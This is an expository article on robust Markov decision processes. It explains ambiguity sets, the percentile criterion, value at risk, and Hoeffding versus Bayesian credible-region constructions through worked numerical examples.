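# Ambiguity sets and posterior credible regions in robust Markov decision processes

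## Decisions under an uncertain model, and the guarantee that is wanted

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. At every step, a decision-maker observes the state of a system, chooses an action and collects a reward. The system then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. In the textbook theory, the decision-maker knows these transition probabilities. In practice, they are usually estimates from limited data, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the estimates may do badly in the real system.

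A robust MDP replaces the single model with a set of candidate models, called the ambiguity set or uncertainty set. The planner looks for the policy that does best against the worst model in the set. How well this works depends almost entirely on which models the set contains. If it contains too few, the worst case offers little protection, and if it contains too many, the planner gives up return to guard against models that the data have all but ruled out. A planner who holds a probability distribution over models might naturally choose a credible region, which is a set that contains the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that this choice is too conservative because smaller sets can support the same confidence in the return. To judge this argument, we need to state exactly what the planner wants to guarantee.

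### A small Markov decision process

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a three-state example that can be solved by hand. The states are a start state s₀, a good state G and a bad state B. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and the other two states give no reward. The system always returns to s₀ from G and B, so only the choice at s₀ matters. Action a₁ leads to G with probability q and to B with probability 1 − q, and action a₂ swaps the two probabilities.

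A policy may depend on the whole history and may randomize. When the planner knows the model, though, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it prescribes one fixed action for each state. The return of a policy π under transition probabilities P is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

ρ(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value function V lists the return from each possible starting state. For a policy that takes action a in state s, it satisfies the Bellman equation

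V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. A state is worth the reward expected at the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever the system lands.

For the policy that always takes a₁, the equation gives V(G) = 1 + γV(s₀) and V(B) = γV(s₀). Substituting these into the equation for s₀ gives V(s₀) = γq / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.7, this is about 3.32, compared with 1.42 for always taking a₂. The value function of the best policy obeys the same equation with a maximum over actions on the right-hand side. It can be found by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This method is dynamic programming, and it accounts for most of the computational convenience of MDPs.

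We can also compute the return from the policy's occupancy vector, which is useful when the rewards are uncertain. This vector gives the expected discounted number of times the policy uses each state and action. Under a₁, its entries are about 5.26 for s₀, 3.32 for G and 1.42 for B. Multiplying each entry by its reward and summing gives the return, here 3.32 × 1.

All of this assumes that q is known. If q is really 0.3, always taking a₁ is the worse of the two policies, and the planner cannot detect this from the Bellman equation.

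### A posterior over models

A Bayesian planner represents uncertainty about the model with a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with data to get a posterior. For transition probabilities the usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors with one positive parameter for each possible next state. Its mean is proportional to the parameters, and it concentrates more tightly around that mean as their total grows. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives the update, which adds to each parameter the number of observed transitions into that state. In an example from Petrik and Russell, a planner starts with the uniform prior Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) and observes 3, 2 and 5 transitions into three states. The posterior is Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), with mean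 (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), while the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives a still smaller example, which the rest of this discussion uses. The start state has one action, which leads to one of three end states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), which results from a uniform prior and eighteen observed transitions, nine into each of the good end states and none into the bad one. Because there is only one action, the planner only has to determine how much return it can guarantee.

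Write p for the probability of the bad end state. The return is 0.25(1 − p) − p, which simplifies to

ρ = 0.25 − 1.25p.

Each component of a Dirichlet vector follows a beta distribution. Here p follows Beta(1, 20), where 20 is the sum of the other two Dirichlet parameters. The mean of p is 1/21, so the mean return is 0.25 − 1.25/21, or about 0.19. A planner who used the observed frequencies would set p to zero and expect a return of 0.25.

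### Doubt about the model and chance within it

The planner faces two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the planner knew that p was exactly 1/21, about one run in twenty-one would still end at −1, and more data would not change that. The literature calls this chance within a known model aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing p is uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, and as Song and colleagues stress, it shrinks as data accumulate.

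*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the model from chance within a known model. A planner worried about the model averages over chance to get one return for each candidate model, then examines how that return varies across models, whereas a planner worried about chance examines how the discounted sum of rewards varies from run to run under one known model. The paper also distinguishes a model that stays fixed throughout from one that is redrawn at each step. The guarantee discussed here concerns a fixed model that the planner does not know.

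Quantiles make sense for either kind of uncertainty, and papers on both use the same words, which causes confusion. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, maximize a quantile of the rewards when the transition probabilities are known. Their method solves a series of simpler problems, each of which minimizes the probability that the reward fails to exceed a target, and raises the target until no policy can do better. This is a different problem from choosing a policy when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In the three-state example, if p is known to be 1/21, the bad outcome has probability below 5%, so the 20% quantile of the reward in a single run is 0.25. The 20% quantile of the return across the posterior is much lower.

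### The floor under the return

Let δ be the failure probability, the largest posterior probability that the planner will accept of the return falling below the promised figure. For a fixed policy, the highest floor that meets this condition is the value at risk (VaR) of its return. For a random quantity X,

VaR[X] = sup { t : Pr(X ≥ t) ≥ 1 − δ },

where sup stands for the largest such t, or the limit of such values. The percentile criterion tells the planner to choose the policy with the highest VaR:

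maximize over π: VaR[ ρ(π, P) ], with P following the posterior.

Finding that policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. The VaR subscript is the failure probability in Lobo and colleagues but the confidence in Benyamine and colleagues, so VaR at level 0.05 in the first paper is VaR at level 0.95 in the second.

In the three-state example, set δ = 0.2. The return is low when p is high, so the planner needs the value c that p exceeds with probability 0.2. For Beta(1, 20) the upper tail has a simple form, Pr(p > c) = (1 − c)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives c = 1 − 0.2^(1/20), about 0.077, and therefore

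VaR = 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.0773 ≈ 0.153.

Lobo and colleagues print 0.17 for this quantity, which is slightly too high because the posterior probability of a return below 0.17 is about 27%. The exact figure, 0.153, is the benchmark for other methods. It also responds to data as a measure of model uncertainty should. With 180 transitions instead of 18, divided equally between the good end states and again with none into the bad one, the floor would rise to about 0.239.

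VaR is indifferent to how bad things get below the floor. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst δ share of the posterior. When X has a continuous distribution,

CVaR[X] = E[ X | X ≤ VaR[X] ].

In the example, the average of p over its worst fifth is c + (1 − c)/21, or about 0.121, so the CVaR of the return is about 0.098. CVaR never exceeds VaR, so a planner can always promise it with the same confidence, but the promised return is lower.

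The meaning of δ depends on whether the guarantee is Bayesian or frequentist. Petrik and Russell point out that the Bayesian reading treats the data as fixed and the true model as random, while the frequentist reading treats the model as fixed and the data as random. The 80% in the example is Bayesian, so it expresses a degree of belief. If the prior was badly off, the return may fall short of the floor more often than the stated 20%.

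### Worst cases over a set

A credible region is any set C of models for which

Pr(P ∈ C | data) ≥ 1 − δ.

Many sets qualify. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025), which uses credible intervals as ambiguity sets, mentions two standard choices. The equal-tailed interval leaves the same probability in each tail, and the narrowest interval contains the points of highest posterior density. For p in the three-state example, the equal-tailed 80% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.109, and the narrowest from 0 to 0.077. The worst return is about 0.114 over the first and 0.153 over the second. It is about a quarter lower over the equal-tailed interval, despite the identical confidence, because that interval excludes some very favourable values of p and includes unfavourable ones to reach 80%.

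In a robust MDP the planner has an ambiguity set 𝒫 and solves the max-min problem

maximize over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P).

If 𝒫 is a credible region, it contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does, a policy's true return is at least as high as its worst return over 𝒫. The worst-case return is therefore a lower bound that holds with the confidence required by the percentile criterion. By the definition of VaR, this bound can't be higher than the VaR of the same policy, but the argument doesn't show how far below it will be.

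Solving the max-min problem for an arbitrary set is itself NP-hard, so most work assumes that the set is rectangular. As *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) describes the assumption, an imagined opponent picks the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action:

𝒫 = { P : P(· | s, a) ∈ 𝒫(s, a) for every s and a }.

A looser version, s-rectangularity, separates the choice by state only and lets the probabilities for different actions in one state depend on each other. The stricter version brings back a Bellman equation, now with a minimum inside:

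V(s) = max over a of min over P(· | s, a) in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

Rectangularity can greatly reduce the return that a planner can guarantee. In the earlier example with states G and B, suppose the planner knows only that q lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Tossing a fair coin between a₁ and a₂ leads to G half the time whatever q is, which guarantees a return of 2.37 with γ = 0.9. The strict rectangular set does not require both actions to share the same q, so the opponent may set the chance of reaching G to 0.4 under a₁ and to 0.2 under a₂, although the first requires q = 0.4 and the second q = 0.8. Against this opponent, the coin toss guarantees only 1.42, and the best policy is to take a₁ every time, which guarantees 1.89.

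When a rectangular set is built from separate credible regions, the probability that at least one region fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities (the union bound). To keep the overall failure probability at or below δ with S states and A actions, the planner therefore allows each region a failure probability of only δ/(SA). With 100 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, each region needs a confidence of 99.95%. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) acknowledges that this becomes impractical when there are many states and actions.

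A good set was easy to find with one unknown number and one policy. A realistic model consists of many probability vectors, and the planner doesn't know in advance which policy the set will be used for. Even in the three-state example, the region Lobo and colleagues build in the usual way, as a ball around the mean of all three probabilities, gives a lower bound on the return of only 0.025, while the posterior allows 0.153. The problem is to find the set of models whose worst case gives the highest guaranteed return at the stated confidence.

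## Percentile optimization, 2005 to 2010

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report published in a journal in 2005, independently developed the theory of robust MDPs. Because the best policy for an estimated model can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, both showed how to compute the policy that performs best in the worst case. Delage and Mannor then required the return to exceed a given floor with a stated probability, and found that the difficulty of the problem depends heavily on which quantities are uncertain.

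### The robust Bellman operator

For a rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator takes any guess at the value function, puts it into the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation given earlier, and returns the result as a new guess.

Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most ε in every state. For any fixed action a and transition probability vector p in 𝒫(s, a), the right-hand sides then differ by at most γε. Taking a minimum over p and a maximum over a cannot widen that gap, so each application of the operator multiplies the largest difference by at most γ. Repeated application therefore converges to a single fixed point, just as it does when the planner knows the model. In the example with good state G and bad state B, where the opponent can hold the chance of reaching G to 0.4 under a₁, the computed value of s₀ starts at zero, passes through 0.36 and 0.65, and converges to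 the 1.89 found above.

The contraction argument shows only that the fixed point exists. The proof that it is also the return the planner can guarantee uses rectangularity. Iyengar describes a game in which the planner announces a policy and an opponent sees it, then picks the transition probabilities. Under rectangularity, the opponent's choice at one state and action doesn't limit any later choice. The minimum over all choices then splits into a minimum over the present choice and a minimum over future ones, and the future minimum is the robust value function of the next state. If the choices constrain each other, the split fails, and the fixed point may be well below the true worst case, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

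An earlier report by Nilim and El Ghaoui gave a robust counterpart of the Bellman equation, but in Iyengar's view it did not prove that the solution was the robust value function. Iyengar also admitted that rectangularity is not always appropriate. It is a particular problem over an infinite horizon, because the opponent may change the transition probabilities between two visits to the same state, even though the planner believes the system is fixed. The consequences are much less serious if the planner is restricted to stationary policies.

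The inner minimum still has to be cheap, since the algorithm solves it for every state and action on every pass. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, used sets defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

𝒫(s, a) = { p : Σ p(s′) ln( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ) ≤ β },

where p̂ is the estimate and β sets the size. When the bound binds, the worst p has a simple form. It multiplies each p̂(s′) by exp(−v(s′)/λ), where v(s′) is the reward plus discounted value of landing in s′, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Only the number λ remains to be found, so a problem with as many unknowns as there are states becomes a search along a line. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness costs practically nothing extra in computation. Iyengar put the added cost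 at typically a factor logarithmic in the number of states.

In the three-outcome example, if p̂ is the posterior mean, the bad end state has a probability of 0.048. With β = 0.05, the opponent can raise that probability to about 0.128, and the worst return falls from 0.19 to about 0.09. The choice of β needs a justification. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers had confined the transition matrix to a polytope fixed in advance, and Iyengar complained that they didn't discuss how to construct one. He based his own sets on the confidence regions of statistical estimation, so a planner could choose the confidence level and use it to determine the size of the set.

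The robust MDPs of 2005 therefore did have a stated confidence level, but it was the confidence that the set contained the true model. This gave only a lower bound on the confidence that the return would reach its worst-case value. The worst model in the set alone determines the result, so a model that the data barely allow counts as much as the most probable one. A planner with a full posterior also knows how probable the different models are, and may reasonably want to use that information.

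### A probability attached to the return

Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, a conference paper of 2007, proposed to put the probability on the return directly. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, developed the idea for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions. Their percentile criterion is a chance constraint, meaning a constraint that has to hold only with a given probability:

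maximize y over y and π, subject to Pr( ρ(π, P, r) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here the return ρ depends on both the rewards r and the transition probabilities P, because either may be uncertain. The largest feasible y for a policy π is its VaR, so this is the percentile criterion defined earlier, written as a constrained optimization problem.

Delage and Mannor presented the criterion as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of the unknown parameters. At δ = 0.5, the planner maximizes the median return. As δ approaches zero, the criterion approaches the worst case over all parameter values in the posterior's support. The 2007 paper also considered a planner who can spend money or time on actions that reduce uncertainty about the parameters, and proposed a cost-effective way to explore.

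### Gaussian rewards and the cone program

The criterion is tractable when the planner knows the transition probabilities and has a Gaussian distribution over the rewards. Let μ be the mean of the reward vector, which has one entry for each state and action, and let Σ be its covariance matrix. The rewards are unknown but fixed, so a single draw applies to the whole run.

Write x for the occupancy vector of a policy. The return is the inner product x · r. Since r is Gaussian, so is x · r, with mean x · μ and variance xᵀΣx. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean minus z standard deviations with probability 1 − δ when z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance constraint is therefore equivalent to

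y ≤ x · μ − z √(xᵀΣx),

and the planner maximizes the right-hand side. This is the mean return minus a multiple of its standard deviation, with z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and z = 0 for δ = 0.5.

The planner can't choose x freely, because it has to come from some policy. A nonnegative vector x is an occupancy vector exactly when, for every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. In words, the expected discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. These constraints are linear. Once the planner has the best x, the policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·), for any state that the policy visits.

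The remaining difficulty is the square root. Factoring the covariance matrix as Σ = LLᵀ makes √(xᵀΣx) the length of the vector Lᵀx. When z ≥ 0, requiring z times this length to be at most a linear expression gives a second-order cone constraint, which is convex, so the whole problem is a second-order cone program. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) notes that commercial solvers handle such programs efficiently. For δ above 0.5, z is negative and the problem is no longer convex, but a planner who wants a guarantee would rarely choose such a δ.

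Under this formula, a randomized policy can score higher than every deterministic one. Suppose there is one state with two actions, γ = 0.9, and the two rewards are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Always taking the same action gives a return with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, so the 95% floor is 10 − 1.645 × 5, or 1.78. Tossing a fair coin at each step leaves the mean at 10 but reduces the standard deviation to 3.54, because the two errors partly cancel, and the floor rises to 4.18. The best policy here has to randomize, although some deterministic policy would be optimal if the reward vector were known. A robust MDP that put each reward at its own 5% quantile would assign 1.78 to every policy, so randomizing would show no benefit.

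A worst case over an ellipsoid of reward vectors would produce the same subtracted term, which connects the cone program to robust optimization. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) points out that the result extends beyond the normal distribution to elliptically symmetric distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids around the centre. The corresponding quantile of the new distribution then replaces the normal quantile z. The main practical limitation, as *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* stresses, is that the planner must supply the precise distribution of the rewards, which data may not determine.

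### What is hard

Delage and Mannor proved that optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard under general parameter uncertainty. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports this result alongside their positive ones. The theorem applies to a class of problems that allows arbitrary distributions, so efficient methods remain possible in special cases such as Gaussian rewards.

Arbitrary distributions make the problem much harder because the planner must also choose which outcomes may fall below the floor. Suppose that the planner knows the transitions and considers 100 reward vectors equally likely. With δ = 0.05, the return may fall below the floor for five of them. Once those five are chosen, maximizing y subject to x · r ≥ y for each of the other 95 vectors is a linear program. But there are about 75 million ways to choose the five, and the number grows rapidly as the list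 gets longer. This count does not prove that the problem is hard, since some method might avoid trying every choice. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, study such finite lists of scenarios, for which the problem remains NP-hard.

Uncertain transitions add a second difficulty because the occupancy vector depends on P. One policy has a different occupancy vector under each candidate model, so the planner can no longer optimize over a single x. The problem may be hard even when the set of models to ignore is already fixed. Exact methods exist for problems with several candidate models. Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, report that earlier integer programming formulations could handle only small instances, and that decomposing the problem by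 model gave large speedups.

Dynamic programming does not easily solve percentile optimization. It summarizes everything after the next step as a single number for each state. A quantile of the return cannot be summarized this way, because the same unknown model governs every step, and whether an action adds to the risk depends on what the policy does elsewhere. Benyamine and colleagues revisited in 2026 the question of which criteria permit dynamic programming.

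### An approximation for Dirichlet posteriors

For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet posterior, Delage and Mannor settled for an approximate solution. Let P̂ be the posterior mean of the transition matrix under a given policy and write the true matrix as P = P̂ + P̃, where P̃ is the error. The value function of the policy is V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, with R the vector of expected rewards and I the identity matrix. Put X̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ and expand in powers of the error:

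V = X̂R + γX̂P̃X̂R + γ²X̂P̃X̂P̃X̂R + …

The first term is the value function V̂ of the mean model. The second averages to zero under the posterior, because P̃ has mean zero. The third does not, and its average depends only on the posterior covariances of the transition probabilities, which are easy to compute for a Dirichlet distribution. If the rewards are known, dropping all later terms leaves an approximation to the posterior mean of the return,

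F(π) = p₀ᵀV̂ + γ²p₀ᵀX̂Q̂V̂,

where the matrix Q̂ collects those covariances, weighted by entries of X̂. Delage and Mannor proposed to choose the policy that maximizes F. The survey gives their theorem: for δ up to 0.5, the floor under this policy falls short of the best possible floor by an amount of order 1/√(δN\*), where N\* is the number of observed transitions from the least-observed state and action.

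δ does not appear in F. The method maximizes something close to the mean and relies on the δ-quantile approaching the mean as data accumulate. By the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the δ-quantile of any random quantity lies at most √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations below its mean. The posterior standard deviation of the return shrinks like 1/√N\*, so the gap shrinks at least that fast. With enough data, the policy with the best mean therefore has nearly the best δ-quantile, but with little data the policy with the best δ-quantile can be quite different.

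Delage and Mannor applied their percentile criterion to machine replacement, in which a factory owner must decide when to repair a deteriorating machine. The problem suits the criterion because breakdowns are rare in the data and expensive. *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) reused the problem as a test case, with uncertain transition probabilities for the deterioration.

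A toy version with invented numbers shows both the merit and the weakness of the approximation. A machine earns 1 in every period that it runs, and after each period it breaks down for good with an unknown probability p. Full maintenance prevents breakdowns but reduces earnings to 0.4 per period. With γ = 0.9, maintaining the machine forever returns 4, while running it without maintenance returns 1/(0.1 + 0.9p).

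Suppose the owner starts from a uniform prior and has watched machines of this type for eight periods without a breakdown. The posterior for p is Beta(1, 9), with mean 0.1. Running the machine under the mean model returns 5.26. The second-order term adds 0.97 because the return is convex in p, so low values of p raise it more than high values lower it. F is therefore 6.23, reasonably close to the exact posterior mean of 6.08. Since this is well above 4, the approximation recommends running the machine without maintenance. But at the 95% level p may be as high as 0.283, so the guaranteed return is only 2.82. An owner who wanted the best guarantee at δ = 0.05 would therefore choose maintenance.

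Suppose the owner has seen 98 periods with nine breakdowns. The mean of p is still 0.1, but the 95% floor for running the machine has risen to about 4.2, and both criteria select the same policy. The theorem describes this convergence, but an owner with eight observations can't use it to determine whether the criteria agree. If some state-action pair has never been observed, N\* is zero and the bound gives no information.

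F is easy to evaluate for any one policy, but it is not concave in the policy, so a search may stop at a local maximum. According to the survey, Delage and Mannor found that global optimization techniques produced useful solutions in practice.

### Nested sets

In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) proposed an approach between a full posterior and a single worst case. The planner specifies nested sets of parameters and a confidence level for each set. Xu and Mannor then choose the policy that maximizes the worst-case expected return over all parameter distributions consistent with these sets and confidence levels.

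In the three-outcome example, the planner might state that p is below 0.034 with probability 0.5, below 0.077 with probability 0.8 and below 0.206 with probability 0.99, and that it is certainly no more than 1. The most damaging distribution has as much probability as possible on the worst point of each set: 0.5 on 0.034, 0.3 on 0.077, 0.19 on 0.206 and 0.01 on 1. The average p is then about 0.089, for an expected return of 0.138. A single worst case over the interval from 0 to 0.089 gives the same return. Xu and Mannor show that their problem reduces in general to a standard robust MDP with one uncertainty set, and that solving it gives the optimal policy in polynomial time under mild conditions.

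The construction uses more of the posterior than a single credible region does, and it keeps the computational advantages of a robust MDP. However, it bounds only an expected value. Given only the four stated probabilities, 0.138 is a lower bound on the posterior mean return, which is 0.19. The method does not tie this bound to a chosen δ, so it does not give a planner a lower bound on the return that holds with 95% confidence.

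### The robust problem as a lower bound

By 2010, a planner with uncertain transitions had a criterion that expressed the desired guarantee but no general way to optimize it. The second-order approximation was tractable, but it applied only to a particular kind of posterior and did not certify a lower bound on the return for the data at hand. A robust MDP guarantees a return that may be lower than the percentile criterion would allow, but the planner can compute that guarantee and rely on it.

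Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) set out this use of the robust problem in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They derive a confidence region from an observed history of the system and compute the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region, which gives the kind of lower bound described earlier. Their method solves convex programs of moderate size and does not require computing any quantile of the return.

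*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* explicitly connects its approach to Delage and Mannor's work and uses rectangular robust MDPs because the percentile problem is NP-hard. Robust MDPs also let the planner choose the statistical model. With more states than observations, a separate Dirichlet posterior for each state and action provides very little information. The paper recommends hierarchical Bayesian models, which use data from one state to inform the estimates for others. Such a posterior rarely has a convenient formula, but the planner can usually draw samples from it and must then build the ambiguity set from those samples.

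## Building the set from posterior samples

The planner must use a finite record of transitions to build a set that contains the true model with a stated probability. Before the Bayesian construction, researchers usually sized this set with a concentration inequality, which limits how far observed frequencies can differ from the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. The Bayesian method replaces the inequality with draws from the posterior. Both methods usually produce a ball around an estimate, measured in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two probability vectors. Petrik and Russell chose this distance because the resulting robust MDPs can be solved very efficiently.

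### Hoeffding sets

Suppose the data contain n transitions from one state and action, and let p̄ be the observed frequencies of the S possible next states. The Hoeffding set is

The ambiguity set for state s and action a is 𝒫(s, a) = { p : ‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ ψ }, with radius ψ = √( (2/n) · ln( SA · 2^S / δ ) ). Here p̄ is the empirical transition distribution, n is the number of transitions observed from (s, a), S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and 1 − δ is the confidence level that the sets for all state-action pairs contain the true transition distributions.

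The factor 2^S comes from counting groups of next states. The L1 distance between p̄ and the true vector is twice the largest gap, over all groups, between a group's observed frequency and its true probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap for any one group exceeds ψ/2 with probability at most exp(−nψ²/2). There are 2^S − 2 groups that are neither empty nor complete, so the probability that at least one gap exceeds ψ/2 is at most (2^S − 2) · exp(−nψ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ/(SA), solving for ψ and rounding 2^S − 2 up to 2^S gives the formula.

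The logarithm splits into S · ln 2 + ln(SA/δ), and the first term dominates in a large problem, so the radius grows like the square root of S for a fixed n. (Petrik and Russell described the growth as linear in an early version of their paper and corrected this in the published version.) To keep the radius constant, n must grow in proportion to S. Since n is the number of observations per state-action pair, and the number of pairs also grows with S, the total data must grow roughly with the square of S.

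With 30 states, 30 actions and δ = 0.05, a radius of 0.2 requires about 1,530 observations of every state-action pair, or 1.4 million in all. With 60 states, it requires 2,600 per pair and 4.7 million in all. Two probability vectors can't be more than 2 apart in L1 distance. In the 30-state problem, the radius is at least 2 whenever a pair has 15 or fewer observations, so the set contains every possible transition vector.

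The three-outcome example has one uncertain state-action pair, with three possible next states and 18 observations. At δ = 0.2, the set is centred on the observed frequencies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and has a radius of 0.64. The opponent can therefore raise the probability of the bad end state to 0.32, which gives a return of −0.15. The posterior supports a lower bound of 0.153 on the return.

To measure how much the 2^S term enlarges the set, Petrik and Russell derived a smaller set for problems in which the planner knows how the next states rank by value. In inventory management, for instance, more stock may never be worth less. With such a ranking, an opponent only has to move probability from the top states to the bottom ones, so the set only has to control the probabilities of groups of the form "the k worst states". There are about S of these groups, and S²A replaces SA · 2^S in the formula.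 In the 30-state problem, a radius of 0.2 then requires 660 observations per pair instead of 1,530.

In their experiments, Petrik and Russell use another, riskier remedy. They shrink the Hoeffding sets by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. In the three-outcome example, this would rule out the bad end state, which never appears in the data, and the method would report a guaranteed return of 0.25. Under the posterior, the true return is below 0.25 with probability 1.

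The original Hoeffding set has the advantage that its guarantee is frequentist and needs no prior, so a badly chosen prior does not weaken it.

### A credible region from posterior draws

A planner with a posterior doesn't need an inequality that covers every possible distribution. The Petrik and Russell construction looks for the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean that leaves out less than δ/(SA) of the posterior:

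ψ = min { ψ′ : Pr( ‖p − p̄‖₁ > ψ′ | data ) < δ/(SA) }.

This radius has no closed form, so the planner estimates it by simulation, separately for each state and action:

1. Draw m transition vectors from the posterior.
2. Average them to get the centre p̄.
3. Compute the L1 distance of each draw from p̄ and sort the distances in increasing order.
4. Take the distance at position (1 − δ/(SA)) · m as the radius.

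The centre stays at the mean. A different centre might allow a smaller ball, but optimizing the centre and the size together would be much harder. The procedure does not depend on the form of the posterior, so it works for hierarchical models as well as for Dirichlet posteriors, which *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says most work on Bayesian reinforcement learning adopts. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) point out in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* that the distance can also change without a new proof. For Hoeffding sets, they had to derive a separate bound for each new norm.

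How much the posterior helps depends on the prior. Petrik and Russell found that a uniform Dirichlet prior gave only a slight improvement over Hoeffding sets on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer moves along a river against the current. The improvement was much larger in an inventory problem where the prior specified the shape of the demand distribution and left only its mean unknown. Russel and colleagues report a bigger difference on RiverSwim than Petrik and Russell did. With 100 samples for each state and action, the 95% guaranteed return was 2,278 for the Bayesian L1 ball and 490 for the Hoeffding ball. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Petrik and Russell measured the distance from the guarantee to the true optimal return, and a guarantee can quadruple and still be far below that optimum.

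Russel and colleagues also lowered the confidence from 95% to 50%. The Bayesian guarantee rose to 8,198, but the Hoeffding guarantee rose only to 498. In the Hoeffding formula, δ appears inside a logarithm next to 2^S, so changing it has little effect on the radius.

The same method appears outside MDPs. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* rebuilds its credible region after each new observation, so the set can shrink as the posterior concentrates. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) chooses investments against a ball whose radius is a constant times the posterior quantile of the distance from the estimate. It cautions that this radius calibrates the ball to the posterior but does not guarantee robustness in finite samples.

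### Why the worst case is safe

Write V_π for the true value function of a policy π, and V̂_π for its robust value function, computed with the worst transition vector in each ball. The Petrik and Russell safety theorem states that

Pr( V̂_π(s) ≤ V_π(s) for every policy π and every state s | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

By the union bound, all the balls contain their true vectors with probability at least 1 − δ, whether or not the posteriors for different states and actions are independent.

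Now suppose that every ball contains its true vector. For any policy π, the robust value function V̂_π is the fixed point of the robust Bellman equation, so a one-step update with the worst vector in each ball returns V̂_π. A one-step update of V̂_π with the true vectors gives at least V̂_π, because each true vector is one of the candidates in the minimum.

Let d be the largest amount by which V̂_π exceeds V_π in any state. The true one-step update leaves V_π unchanged and shrinks differences by the factor γ, so if d were positive, V̂_π could exceed V_π by at most γd. That would mean d ≤ γd, which is impossible because γ is below 1. The robust value is therefore no higher than the true value in any state.

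The containment step does not depend on the policy, so the bound holds for all policies at once. A planner can therefore choose the policy with the highest robust return and promise that return. Hoeffding sets give the same uniform guarantee, and uniformity is necessary there because the chosen policy varies with the random data. For a Bayesian planner, the data are fixed, so a bound for the chosen policy alone would be enough.

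A bound can be safe without being useful. Petrik and Russell note that a planner who assumes the lowest possible reward at every step gets a bound that is certain to be safe.

### The credible region in the three-outcome example

Lobo and colleagues applied the sampling procedure to a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior with δ = 0.2. They obtained a radius of 0.277 from 100 draws.

Finding the worst case over an L1 ball is simple. The opponent moves probability from the best outcomes to the worst. Each move changes two entries of the vector, so a radius of ψ lets the opponent move ψ/2 in total. Russel and colleagues use this to show that, in general, the worst value over the ball is at least the mean value minus ψ/2 times the difference between the highest and lowest values. The bound is exact here because both good end states have the same reward.

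The posterior mean is (0.476, 0.476, 0.048). The opponent moves 0.277/2, or 0.1385, to the bad end state and raises its probability to 0.186. The worst-case return is

0.25 − 1.25 × 0.186 ≈ 0.017.

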